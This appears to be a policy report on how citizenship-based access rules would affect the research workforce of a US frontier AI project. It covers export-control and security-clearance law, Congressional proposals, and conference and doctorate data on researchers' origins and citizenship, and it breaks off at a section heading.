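# Citizenship rules and the AI research workforce: what nationality-based exclusion would cost a frontier AI project

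## Which citizenship rules might a frontier AI project adopt?

A frontier AI project is an organisation that trains the most capable AI systems of its day. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do this work, but one or more governments could also run such a project. Many AI experts in the United States are not US citizens, so any frontier project there has to decide whether citizenship should affect who joins it and who may use its unreleased models. A nationality rule admits or bars people by citizenship, regardless of their individual record. Under individual vetting, the project instead screens each person's ties, conduct and finances, with more scrutiny for more sensitive access.

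The main reason to restrict access is the fear that a rival state will steal the technology. Training produces a model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves, and whoever copies them has the model without paying to train it. An employee can also carry training methods away without copying a file. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) reported in November that labs were hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter this threat, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA. The law may also leave a project little choice but to restrict access, either because export controls cover what its staff would see or because the government has classified the work.

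Such restrictions would apply to people whose job is to make AI safer. Frontier companies employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, according to the Institute for Law & AI's report *Building AI Surge Capacity*. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and check that they do. A researcher testing whether a new model misleads its testers needs that model before release, often without the safeguards of the public version, and a researcher studying its internal workings needs the weights. Export lawyers worry most about these kinds of access. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* lists unreleased models, weights, source code and evaluation workflows. The article gives the example of a pre-release test of whether a model can help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. If it can, the test itself may release controlled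 information to whoever is running it.

### Birthplace, first degree, residence and citizenship

Arguments about "foreign" researchers often confuse four facts about a person: birthplace, first degree, right to live in the United States, and citizenship. An invented researcher, for example, is born in Chengdu as a Chinese citizen. She earns her first degree in Beijing in 2010 and a doctorate in California in 2016, then joins a US lab on a work visa. She receives a green card in 2020, which makes her a lawful permanent resident, and becomes a US citizen in 2025. Her right to live in the United States changes several times and her citizenship changes once, but her birthplace and first degree stay the same.

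Most data on AI talent would count her as Chinese in every one of those years. Such data usually classify researchers by origin, meaning the country of their first degree, because public CVs list degrees but not citizenship. Counting by origin can include people who are not Chinese citizens and miss people who are. After 2025 this researcher is an American with Chinese origin. A Chinese citizen who came to the United States at eighteen and took a first degree there has American origin, and a Malaysian who studied in Beijing has Chinese origin. A count by origin therefore gives a rough estimate of how many people a citizenship rule would exclude, but it is unreliable for identifying them.

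### Six possible rules

The options differ in where they draw the line and in whether they draw one at all:

1. US citizens only.
2. US persons only. In export law a US person is a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. Anyone else is a foreign person.
3. Citizens of the United States and of listed allies.
4. Everyone except nationals of named rival states, with China the most important name on any such list.
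5. Individual vetting with no nationality bar.
6. A joint project that includes both the United States and China and is open to nationals of both.

The table shows how each rule would apply to the invented career, assuming that a US citizen always passes rules 3 and 4, whatever citizenship she held before.

| Rule | 2010: Beijing degree | 2016: US doctorate, work visa | 2020: green card | 2025: US citizen |
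|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. US citizens only | Barred | Barred | Barred | Admitted |
| 2. US persons only | Barred | Barred | Admitted | Admitted |
| 3. US and allied citizens | Barred | Barred | Barred | Admitted |
| 4. All but named rivals | Barred | Barred | Barred | Admitted |
| 5. Individual vetting | Depends on her record | Depends on her record | Depends on her record | Depends on her record |
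| 6. Joint project | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |

For most foreigners, a ban on named rivals is milder than a rule that excludes every foreign person. A Canadian or Indian colleague on a work visa would keep her job under rule 4 but lose it under rule 2. Rule 4 is stricter for a Chinese citizen with a green card, because rule 2 admits her five years earlier. Rule 4 would also exclude a Chinese dissident who has won asylum, since she is still a Chinese national, while rule 2 would admit her as a US person. The effect of the allied rule depends heavily on whether the list includes India, which is less certain than Canada's inclusion.

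Rules 3 and 4 also need a clause for people who have changed citizenship outside the United States. Suppose the researcher had moved from Beijing to Toronto, become a Canadian citizen, and only then moved to California. US export law has two tests for nationality, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* sets out. The rules for commercial technology count only her most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so they would treat her as Canadian. The rules for arms count every country where she has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, so they would treat her as Chinese as well. An allied project that copied the arms rules would therefore turn away some citizens of allied countries.

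### Deemed exports

Existing law contains pieces of most of these rules. The US-persons rule comes closest to the law on deemed exports. If an engineer at an American firm explains a controlled manufacturing process to a colleague who is a foreign person, the conversation is an export to the colleague's country, even if the two work in the same office, and the firm may need a licence for it. The regulation, *§ 734.13 Export*, comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls on commercial technology. It covers technology and source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs.

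The regulations cover students, scholars and researchers on visas but exempt US persons, meaning citizens, green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The hypothetical researcher therefore stops being covered by this law in 2020, five years before she naturalises. The bureau's *Deemed exports* explains that in unclear cases officials weigh a person's family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country counts.

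How far this applies to a frontier model is less settled. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule placed a specific export control on the weights of advanced models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the government later said it would not enforce the rule, and that a new regulation, effective 19 November 2026, formally rescinded it and removed the control on weights. Export controls can still apply more narrowly. Just Security describes how a model's output can itself be controlled technology, depending on what a user asks and receives. The government can also still act against a single company, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it required a licence for any foreign person's access to two Anthropic models.

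Where a licence is required, how hard it is to get depends on nationality. Just Security notes that exceptions let firms release certain controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, a smaller-scale version of the allied rule. No comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. An employer must apply for each of them separately, with a résumé that officials assess for the risk of diversion, and must keep the person away from the controlled work until officials decide. The arms regulations are stricter, with a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. Their definitions (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) distinguish US from foreign persons in much the same way, so a researcher with a green card avoids this difficulty too.

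Section 126.18 of the arms regulations also provides a precedent for individual vetting. It permits certain transfers to foreign employees if the employer screens those employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries: regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, or business and financial ties. According to Just Security, nationality alone does not bar access under that provision.

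### Security clearances

Rule 1, US citizens only, would apply to a project if the government classified its work. A security clearance is a government finding that a person may see classified information. Executive Order 12968 (Federal Register 1995) reserves eligibility for US citizens with a completed investigation and a history that shows loyalty, reliability and freedom from conflicting allegiances. The order requires citizenship but commits the government not to discriminate by national origin when it grants access, the same distinction that the invented career illustrates. On paper, the researcher from Chengdu is therefore eligible from 2025 on the same terms as someone born in Ohio. Investigators may still ask about relatives in China, since any doubt counts against the applicant.

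The order makes a narrow exception for non-citizens with special expertise. An agency may give them limited access for a specific project if it has compelling reasons and if investigators can properly examine the previous ten years of the person's life. For the hypothetical researcher in 2016, those ten years would go back to 2006 and include her whole degree in Beijing. The access is also limited to what the US government has decided it may release to the person's own country, which can hardly be much for a Chinese citizen.

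For employees of government contractors, the exception is a Limited Access Authorization. Under section 117.10 of the federal regulations in the eCFR, officials may grant one only in rare circumstances, when a non-citizen has unusual skills that a particular contract urgently needs and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. It never covers Top Secret material, nuclear weapons data or intelligence. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* adds that the authorization goes no higher than Secret and ends with the project. In another small version of the allied rule, citizens of NATO countries can also get access to NATO's own classified information for a specific NATO contract, with a certificate from their government.

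A classified frontier project would lose time waiting for security clearances even for its American staff. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that a Secret clearance typically takes several months and that a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take from six months to more than a year. Those estimates come from work on bringing outside experts into government during an AI crisis, but the project's staff would face the same queue.

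The joint project, rule 6, conflicts with nearly all of this law. Chinese members could not hold clearances, would need individual licences for controlled commercial technology, and would face a policy of denial for anything under the arms regulations. The US government would have to write exemptions before the project could share its most sensitive work with them.

### Proposals in Washington

The most explicit call for a nationality rule concerns the Department of Energy's national laboratories. On 13 January 2026, eleven Republican senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese nationals from "any national laboratory site, information, or technology". They were led by Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Mike Lee, who chairs the Energy and Natural Resources Committee. In their letter, *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026),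 they presented the ban as a way to protect the Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme that President Trump launched in November 2025 and that relies on the seventeen laboratories. They also argued that vetting would be inadequate.

The senators' proposal is a strict form of rule 4 with one country on the list. It includes no waiver and does not distinguish between classified and open research. The senators counted about 3,200 Chinese nationals whom the laboratories had approved for access in fiscal year 2024, and complained that the figure left out permanent residents, who they believed would add hundreds or thousands more Chinese citizens. On that wording, the ban would cover the invented researcher between 2020 and 2025, even though export law no longer classed her as a foreign person in those years.

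Cotton's earlier bill, the GATE Act, is broader but less strict. It would keep scientists from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba out of the same laboratories unless the Energy Department and the intelligence community granted a waiver, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The sponsors introduced it in March 2025, and in June 2026 Democrats on the energy committee were blocking it, according to *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). The two senators wrote to Wright again that month, citing department figures for fiscal year 2025: about 2,100 Chinese nationals in formal employment, 1,300 on long-term research assignments and 1,900 on short visits (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). One person may be counted in more than one category, so the figures do not add up to a headcount.

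None of this would bind the companies that train the leading models, and the proposals for them have been vaguer. Just Security cites a report in The Information that administration officials had floated barring foreign employees from access to frontier models at US labs, and that industry pushback kept the idea out of an executive order in June 2026. "Foreign employees" could mean all non-citizens or only those without green cards, which is the difference between rules 1 and 2. A presidential memorandum from the same month was closer to rule 5. It directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed personnel vetting as one kind of help the agencies might offer.

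Just Security makes the fullest case for that approach. It proposes checking only immigration status and government watch lists for most employees. Staff who query unreleased models or run weapons-related and cyber evaluations would face a review of their foreign contacts, and the few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation. The SL5 Task Force, a group that drafts security standards for AI, has proposed a similar gradation. Even under its own scheme, Just Security expects that labs may have to exclude Chinese nationals from some evaluations designed to draw out weapons-related answers, however well those employees do in vetting, because of the policy of denial in the arms regulations.

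## Where do leading AI researchers come from, and where do they work?

The effect of each of these rules on a frontier project depends first on who is in its hiring pool. No public register of AI researchers exists, so analysts estimate the pool from samples of people who publish. Many of the figures in circulation trace back to the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the think tank MacroPolo started in 2020 at the Paulson Institute in Chicago. In both of its editions, and in a 2025 study that copied its method, roughly two-thirds of the leading researchers at US institutions earned their first degrees abroad, more of them in China than in any other foreign country. The main change since 2019 is that far more Chinese graduates now stay in China.

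### How MacroPolo built its tracker

MacroPolo studied researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading annual AI research conference. Because the conference accepts between a fifth and a quarter of submissions, MacroPolo treated these researchers as roughly the top 20% of AI research talent. That label is loose because the acceptance rate is for papers rather than people, and many AI researchers never submit to NeurIPS.

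MacroPolo's pilot study, *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), identified the 1,087 authors at the 2018 conference who had Chinese surnames, drew a random sample of 69 and looked up where each had studied and worked. It estimated that about a quarter of all 3,824 authors were Chinese-born. The method missed any Chinese researchers whose surnames did not look Chinese, and some results rested on very few cases. The estimate that 78% of Chinese researchers with US graduate training had stayed with US institutions came from 14 people, 11 of whom had stayed. MacroPolo put the margin of error on that figure at 22 percentage points.

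For the tracker proper, MacroPolo dropped the surname filter and sampled papers instead. As MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* explains, its staff drew 175 accepted papers at random from the 2019 conference, with 675 authors, and 186 from the 2022 conference, with 867. They then searched LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources for every author and filled in the same fields each time:

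1. The university and country of the first degree.
2. The university and country of the highest graduate degree, finished or in progress.
3. The current employer, with both the country where the person works and the country of the employer's headquarters.
4. Whether the person is still a graduate student, and whether the employer is a company or a university.

If an author listed several employers, the staff used the email address on the paper to choose one. For the hypothetical researcher from Chengdu, the data would list China for her first degree and the United States for both her doctorate and her employer.

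MacroPolo states a margin of error of 7 percentage points at 95% confidence, about what a random draw of 186 papers gives (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 186) ≈ 0.07). Treating all 867 authors as separate draws would cut the margin to about 3 points, but co-authors often share an employer, so the wider margin is safer. A gap of two or three points in these data therefore means little, and the margins are wider still for subgroups such as authors at US institutions.

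Two of MacroPolo's counting choices affect how well its figures apply to a frontier project. First, it counted graduate students as working at their universities. MacroPolo calculated in *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) that sending home every international student would remove more than 60% of the top-tier students in the United States and nearly 20% of all the country's top-tier researchers. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that about a third of the American pool in 2019 were still students, whom a frontier project might hire one day but did not yet employ. Second, MacroPolo assigned institutions to countries by headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing added to the American total even if he had never lived in the United States.

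### Results for 2019, 2022 and 2025

MacroPolo closed in 2025, before that year's conference, and two other groups continued its count. The Economist repeated the analysis on about 4,000 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2025. Its results appear in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* and in VnEconomy's Vietnamese-language report *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, which credits part of the work to MacroPolo even though it had already closed.

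The larger study is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. It uses career histories from OpenReview, where researchers submit papers to NeurIPS and describe their own education and jobs. AI coding tools processed the records and people checked the results, according to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. The study obtained full histories for 10,280 of the conference's 25,677 authors.

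The table compares the editions. The figures for 2019 and 2022 are MacroPolo's unless marked otherwise. Some of them come secondhand from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), and some of the 2022 figures come secondhand from Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
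| Authors in the sample | 675 | 867 | The Economist about 4,000; Carnegie 10,280 |
| **All authors** | | | |
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | The Economist 51%; Carnegie 57% |
| First degree in the US | 20% | 18% | The Economist 12%; Carnegie 13% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% | The Economist 37%; Carnegie 41% |
| Work in the US | 59% | 42% | Carnegie 34% |
| **Authors working in the US** | | | |
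| First degree in China | 27% | 38% | The Economist 35% |
| First degree in the US | 31% | 37% | Carnegie 34% |
| **Authors with a Chinese first degree** | | | |
| Work in China | 34% | Carnegie 57% | The Economist 68%; Carnegie 69% |

The rise in the Chinese-origin share from 29% to more than half is far too large to be sampling error. The fall in the American-origin share between 2019 and 2022 could be sampling error, but the further drop to 12% or 13% by 2025 is harder to dismiss because two separate analyses found it. Those analyses differ by six points on China's share, more than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. The most likely cause is that the Carnegie team tracked only authors with a complete OpenReview history. If authors who studied in China fill in their profiles more often than others, the team's 57% estimate is too high.

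The number of researchers in the United States grew even as the American share fell, because the conference itself grew, from 9,617 individual authors in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. If the sampled authors resemble the rest, the number working at US institutions roughly doubled, from a little over 4,000 to nearly 9,000. The number of Chinese origin among them also doubled, from about 1,500 to about 3,000, taking MacroPolo's 38% for 2022 and The Economist's 35% for 2025. These figures are rough, since each is the product of two estimates, but they suggest that the table reflects much faster growth in China rather than an exodus from America.

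MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that Americans were the largest group by origin among top-tier AI researchers at US institutions in 2019. By 2022, 38% were of Chinese origin and 37% of American origin, a difference too small for MacroPolo's sample to resolve. The two groups' combined share rose from 58% to 75% over those three years, so the share from everywhere else fell from 42% to 25%. Researchers from everywhere else include most of the people whom a rule for US and allied citizens would admit and a rule for US citizens alone would exclude, so their smaller share narrows the difference between the two rules.

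The 2025 analyses disagree about how the Chinese share has changed since 2022. The Economist's 35% is slightly below MacroPolo's 38% for 2022, while the Carnegie Endowment reports that the share of US-based researchers with Chinese first degrees rose by four points over the same period. The comparisons use different baselines. Ma and Yang recalculated 2022 with a sample of 3,153 authors and placed 46% of the cohort in the United States, compared with MacroPolo's 42%. The three-point drop and the four-point rise are both within MacroPolo's margin of error, so the safest reading is that the Chinese share has stayed between a third and a little over two-fifths.

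Counts in the Hindustan Times put a ceiling on the share of leading researchers in the United States who have Chinese first degrees. Of the 5,903 researchers with Chinese first degrees in the 2025 cohort, 69% worked in China, which leaves about 1,830 elsewhere. If all of them had worked in the United States, they would have made up 52% of the roughly 3,500 researchers there. Only 10% of the 411 researchers with Indian first degrees worked in India, so at most 370 worked in the United States. If first degrees matched citizenship exactly, India's place on a list of allies would therefore affect at most about a tenth of the leading researchers at US institutions.

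### Chinese graduates who stay in China

In 2019 about a third of the researchers with Chinese first degrees worked in China, and 56% were in the United States. Most had left for graduate school and not gone back. Among those who finished graduate studies in the United States, 88% had stayed there, according to MacroPolo. The share working in China rose to 57% by 2022 and to 68% or 69% by 2025. The Carnegie Endowment suggests this is because China's AI industry now offers the country's graduates plenty of jobs and because tighter US visa rules have made it harder for them to leave, especially for graduate students in science and engineering.

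China's share of the workforce has therefore grown for two reasons. Chinese universities supply more of the world's NeurIPS authors, and a larger proportion of them stay in China. In the Carnegie data for 2022, 46% of authors had Chinese first degrees and 57% of those worked in China, so about 26% of all authors had both studied and worked there. By 2025 the two shares were 57% and 69%, which raised the total to about 39%. If the proportion staying had remained at 57%, the total would have been about 33%, so roughly half of the gain came from more Chinese graduates and half from more of them staying. Visa policy could plausibly influence how many stay, but it can do little about how many researchers Chinese universities produce.

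The United States, by contrast, still relies on researchers who took their first degrees abroad. Only 34% of the roughly 3,500 researchers working there in the 2025 cohort had American first degrees, whereas 97% of those working in China had Chinese ones, the Hindustan Times calculates. Between first degree and current workplace, the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. The United States had 30 researchers of Chinese origin for every researcher of American origin in China, down from 46 in 2022.

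The Economist projected that China could have twice as many of these researchers as the United States by 2028, according to VnEconomy. Extending the Carnegie figures in a straight line gives a similar result. From 2022 to 2025, the share working in China rose by 14 points and the share working in the United States fell by 12. Another three years at that pace would bring the shares to about 55% and 22%. But two data points are weak evidence for a projection, and the trend could change quickly if either country changed its visa rules or if Chinese AI firms slowed their hiring.

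### An unverified "version 3.0"

Another set of figures shows nearly the opposite. A page headed *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labelled version 3.0 and carrying MacroPolo's name, reports that 72% of China-educated researchers are in the United States and only 11% are in China. A briefing sheet from NSPC Batten (2026), a policy centre at the University of Virginia, repeats the 72% figure and credits it only to "one AI research tracker".

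There are good reasons to doubt that MacroPolo produced the page. It is on a website presented as MacroPolo's archive, where a farewell notice from MacroPolo's team says no new work will appear. The Carnegie Endowment calls its own 2026 study version 3.0 and describes it as the only continuous study of elite AI talent over the past six years. The archive site's *Methodology* page has only a few generic lines, while MacroPolo's own method note described its sampling in detail.

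The page's numbers are also inconsistent. It claims to cover all authors at three conferences that accepted about 9,000 papers in total, but counts only 4,622 researchers. NeurIPS 2022 alone had more than twice that many authors on fewer than a third as many papers. The page also states that 16% of top China-educated researchers were working in China in 2019, but MacroPolo's figure for that year was 34%. Its claim that US institutions employ 59% of elite researchers exactly matches MacroPolo's 2019 result, and its 11% figure matches the share of all researchers, whatever their origin, who worked in China that year. Someone may have relabeled old figures. The page has no named author or usable dataset, so this cannot be confirmed, and the estimates in the following sections do not use the page.

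### The most prolific and most cited researchers

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University looked only at established leaders, whereas a sample of conference authors also includes first-year doctoral students. CSET used AI papers published from 2010 to 2021 by authors with US affiliations to list the 100 people with the most papers, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index. A researcher has an h-index of 50 if 50 of her papers have at least 50 citations each. Because the lists overlapped, they included 217 people in total.

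The analysts then went through CVs, official biographies, LinkedIn profiles and press coverage, and classified 70% of the 217 as foreign-born or foreign-educated. China was the most common place of origin, with 50 researchers, followed by India with 14, the United Kingdom with 10 and Taiwan with 9. In September 2022, 87% of the foreign-born or foreign-educated group still had a US affiliation. MacroPolo found a similar share, 88%, among Chinese researchers with US graduate training, and Sheehan and Zhuang later found that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers from the 2019 sample were still at US institutions.

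The 70% is close to the tracker's 69% for its 2019 US group, but this is partly luck because the definitions differ. CSET's foreign group includes anyone who was born, went to high school or earned any degree abroad, so an American with a master's from Oxford would qualify. CSET also left doubtful cases out of that group, which lowers the figure. Its analysts make no claim about anyone's immigration status. Many of the 217 researchers were late in their careers or retired, and people who came to the United States decades ago have had time to become citizens. China's 50 researchers are 23% of the list, below the 27% in MacroPolo's 2019 sample, which included many more young people.

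CSET also found that where leading researchers work depends on how "leading" is defined. Of the 100 most cited researchers, 61 worked in industry. University researchers dominated the lists ranked by number of papers and by h-index, which together included fewer than 61 industry researchers. Counting citations therefore picks up more of the people in company laboratories whose results others build on.

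### Who the conference samples miss

A frontier project most needs the people who train the largest models, and they are the ones a conference sample is most likely to miss. OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals keep much of their training research private, and an engineer who spends a year making a training run stable may publish nothing about it. The Carnegie sample over-represents universities and under-represents industry, as the Hindustan Times notes. Ma and Yang say that this changes the findings for Europe but not for the United States or China. That may well be right for the broad flow of people between the two countries, but it is less reassuring for a project that would hire from perhaps half a dozen companies.

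The ranking of employers shows how far NeurIPS has moved from industry. In 2022 Google had more of these researchers than any other institution. In 2025 the top three were Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST, Stan reports. Few people in the industry would conclude that those three universities are now the best places to build a frontier model. Universities with many doctoral students do well in such a ranking because doctoral students need publications. Nearly half of the leading researchers in China are still students, compared with 30% in Western countries, according to VnEconomy, which cites the data company Digital Science.

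NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025, so researchers whose work would have been rejected in 2019 may now get in. Comparisons over time therefore mix changes in where elite researchers live with changes in who counts as elite. To guard against this, MacroPolo also studied researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, whom it treated as the top 2%. At the 2018 conference, only 10 of these 113 researchers (9%) were Chinese-born, compared with about 25% of authors overall, and all ten were at US institutions or about to join one. MacroPolo found that the United States was still by far the leading destination for this group in 2022. At least until then, the broad sample overstated China's strength among the researchers frontier companies compete hardest to hire.

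MacroPolo argues that conference papers are a better measure than citations, because researchers can inflate citations by trading them and survey articles attract them easily. It also notes that citation studies tend to give China a much larger share of AI research, especially when they include more than 100,000 papers and set a low bar for citations. Broad headcounts give China a larger share too. Digital Science counts more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined, according to City AM. Measuring by NeurIPS papers therefore makes China look weaker than the broadest counts do, but stronger than counting only oral presenters did.

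First degrees are also an unreliable guide to citizenship. In its pilot study, MacroPolo used the location of a person's high school where it could find one, and it acknowledged that relying on first degrees might slightly understate the Chinese share. The tracker used first degrees alone. It probably counts too many older researchers as foreign, because more of them have naturalised than younger ones. CSET cites survey evidence that about 74% of foreign-born graduates of top American AI doctoral programmes planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship once they became eligible.

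Reports on the data often treat origin as citizenship. MacroPolo itself called 42% of its 2022 sample "foreign nationals", though it had established only that they worked outside the country of their first degree. VnEconomy reported The Economist's 35% figure as the share of researchers at American institutions who are Chinese. A reader who took either claim literally would overestimate how many people a nationality rule would remove from the American workforce.

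The conference data give a fair picture of the wider pool that a frontier project recruits from, but a poor one of the staff who already work on frontier models. The contributor lists that companies publish with their models are a more direct source on those staff, though shorter and patchier.

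## How many researchers in US labs are not US citizens?

No public dataset records the citizenship of people who work at frontier AI companies, so any estimate has to combine staff lists, university records and immigration rules. Together, these suggest that about half of the research staff in the companies' US offices are not US citizens, and that about a fifth of the staff are not US persons, meaning that they also lack a green card or protected status. Both estimates could be well off, mainly because they depend on assumptions about how long researchers wait for green cards.

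### Staff lists from Meta and OpenAI

In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced a Superintelligence Lab and named 11 researchers who were joining it. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan) reported that all 11 were immigrants who had studied in other countries. Seven were born in China, according to a memo seen by The New York Times.

A month later, an X user posted a spreadsheet that supposedly listed all 44 people in the lab and came from an anonymous Meta employee. According to Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI*, half of the 44 were "from China" and 75% were first-generation immigrants. NDTV also reported the list, but described the people on it as "allegedly" working on the project.

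The Economist looked into 483 contributors credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 model and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution.

| | Meta's first named hires | Meta's leaked list | GPT-5 contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | 44 | 483 |
| Who they are | Researchers | 70% researchers | Researchers plus marketing, design and leadership staff |
| What the figure measures | Birth in China | "From China", undefined | Any degree from a Chinese institution |
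| Share | 64% | 50% | 15% |

Much of the gap is probably because the OpenAI count includes marketing, design and leadership staff. Fifteen per cent of 483 is about 72 people. If half of the 483 did research and all 72 were among them, the share among researchers would be 30%. That is close to the 35% of NeurIPS authors at US institutions who have Chinese first degrees, but the 30% depends on a guess about how many contributors do research.

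The sources' different definitions of "Chinese" widen the gap further. A researcher who was born in Shanghai and earned all her degrees in Michigan counts as Chinese in the memo but not in The Economist's figure. The Meta numbers also describe a small group that the company recruited very selectively, largely from its rivals. Of the people on the leaked list, 40% came from OpenAI and 20% from Google DeepMind. In a group of 11, each person changes the share by about nine percentage points. The OpenAI figure is the better guide to a whole company, and the Meta figures to the small number of researchers whom companies compete hardest to hire.

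None of these sources gives anyone's citizenship. Neowin's article first describes staff as "from China" and later as "Chinese nationals", though some of them may have been US citizens for years. The list's figure for first-generation immigrants is more useful. Almost every non-citizen in the United States is an immigrant, so if the list is genuine, at most about 33 of the 44 people lacked US citizenship. The true number was probably lower because some immigrants will have naturalised.

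Visa approvals are not a reliable count of noncitizen researchers either. Meta received about 6,300 approvals in 2025 for H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, according to Metz and Tan. That total covers the whole company, not only AI staff, and leaves out people with other visas or green cards.

### New doctorates by citizenship

Better citizenship data exist for people who earn doctorates at US universities. Frontier labs recruit heavily from this group. Three-quarters of the people on the leaked Meta list held PhDs. *Doctoral Programs*, the Computing Research Association's survey of university departments, reports that 62% of new computing PhDs from US universities whose jobs were known in 2025 went into industry.

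The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation, surveys people as they complete research doctorates. Of the 2,595 who earned one in computing in 2024, 57.7% held temporary visas, 37.1% were citizens or permanent residents, and 5.1% did not report their status, according to NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. Among those who reported their status, 61% held temporary visas, which is the figure in NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*.

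The Computing Research Association's figures are similar after the same adjustment. Of 1,909 computer science doctorates in 2025, 962 (50%) went to nonresidents. Departments could not give the residency of 410 graduates, and nonresidents made up 64% of the rest. A small number of the 1,909 degrees came from Canadian universities.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) uses a much wider definition of AI training, which covers degrees in 154 fields, including chemical and mechanical engineering. It found that non-citizens earned 59% of the doctorates in these fields in 2022, and that their share had been above half since 2003. The executive summary gives the share as "nearly half", which contradicts the report's own data, so 59% is the figure to use.

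The three sources therefore agree on roughly 60%. The non-citizen share at graduation is probably higher, because NCSES counts green-card holders together with citizens. *Immigrants in U.S. Doctoral Programs*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that favours lower immigration, indicates how much higher. It uses the same survey and covers all fields in 2022, when temporary-visa holders earned 35% of all US doctorates and 75% of those that went to immigrants. Green-card holders and naturalised citizens therefore earned about 12% of the total. If computing is similar, the non-citizen share of its new doctorates is between 61% and the low seventies.

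This share is unlikely to fall soon unless foreign students stop coming. Of the students with known residency who started computer science doctorates in 2025, 70% were nonresidents. By contrast, the Council of Economic Advisers found that only 11% of AI-related bachelor's degrees went to non-citizens in 2022, so an American bachelor's degree is a fairly reliable sign of American citizenship.

### How many foreign graduates stay

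Some of these graduates leave the country. The stay rate is the share of foreign graduates who remain in the host country some years later. NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026) gives the following rates for people who were living in the United States in February 2023:

| Group | About 5 years after the doctorate | About 10 years after |
|---|---|---|
| All science and engineering | 73% | 68% |
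| Computing and mathematics | 75% | 76% |
| Chinese citizens, all science and engineering | 83% | 85% |
| Indian citizens, all science and engineering | 86% | 75% |

The two columns cover different graduating classes, so a ten-year rate can be higher than a five-year one. The estimates also vary considerably between surveys. In the 2021 survey, the rates for computing and mathematics were 79% after five years and 63% after ten, according to NCSES's *Temporary visa holders receiving S&E doctorates in 2015–17 and 2010–12* (2024).

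The survey may overstate how many graduates stay, because those who have moved abroad are less likely to answer it. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem by tracing graduates through the addresses on their published papers. About 10% of all US-trained science and engineering PhDs, Americans included, had left within five years and about 25% within fifteen. If everyone who left was foreign, about three-quarters of the foreign graduates were still in the country after five years, in line with NCSES, and about half after fifteen. Among graduates whose dissertations concerned AI, again including Americans, between 20% and 30% had left within fifteen years. The method covers only people who kept publishing, so it probably misses many who joined frontier companies.

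Both sources describe people who graduated years ago, and more recent graduates may be leaving the United States sooner. In physics, 29% of non-citizens who earned US doctorates in the 2024–25 academic year left soon afterwards, up from earlier years, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). In computing, the Computing Research Association found that among 2025 graduates of US universities, 93% of those whose location was known took their first job in the United States. The location of 621 of the 2,093 graduates was unknown, however, and people who move abroad may be harder for departments to trace.

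By a rough calculation, emigration lowers the 61% share only modestly. If 75% of the temporary-visa holders are still in the country after five years, along with 95% of the citizens and green-card holders (the 95% is an assumption), then about 46 people who graduated on temporary visas and 37 others remain for every 100 new PhDs. The temporary-visa group's share falls to 55%.

Emigration also changes which countries the remaining researchers come from. Chinese and Indian citizens made up 48% of the temporary-visa holders who earned science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019, but 55% of those still in the United States in 2023, according to figures in NCSES's *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025). People born in these two countries also wait longest for green cards, so the groups most likely to stay take the longest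 to become citizens.

### From student visa to citizenship

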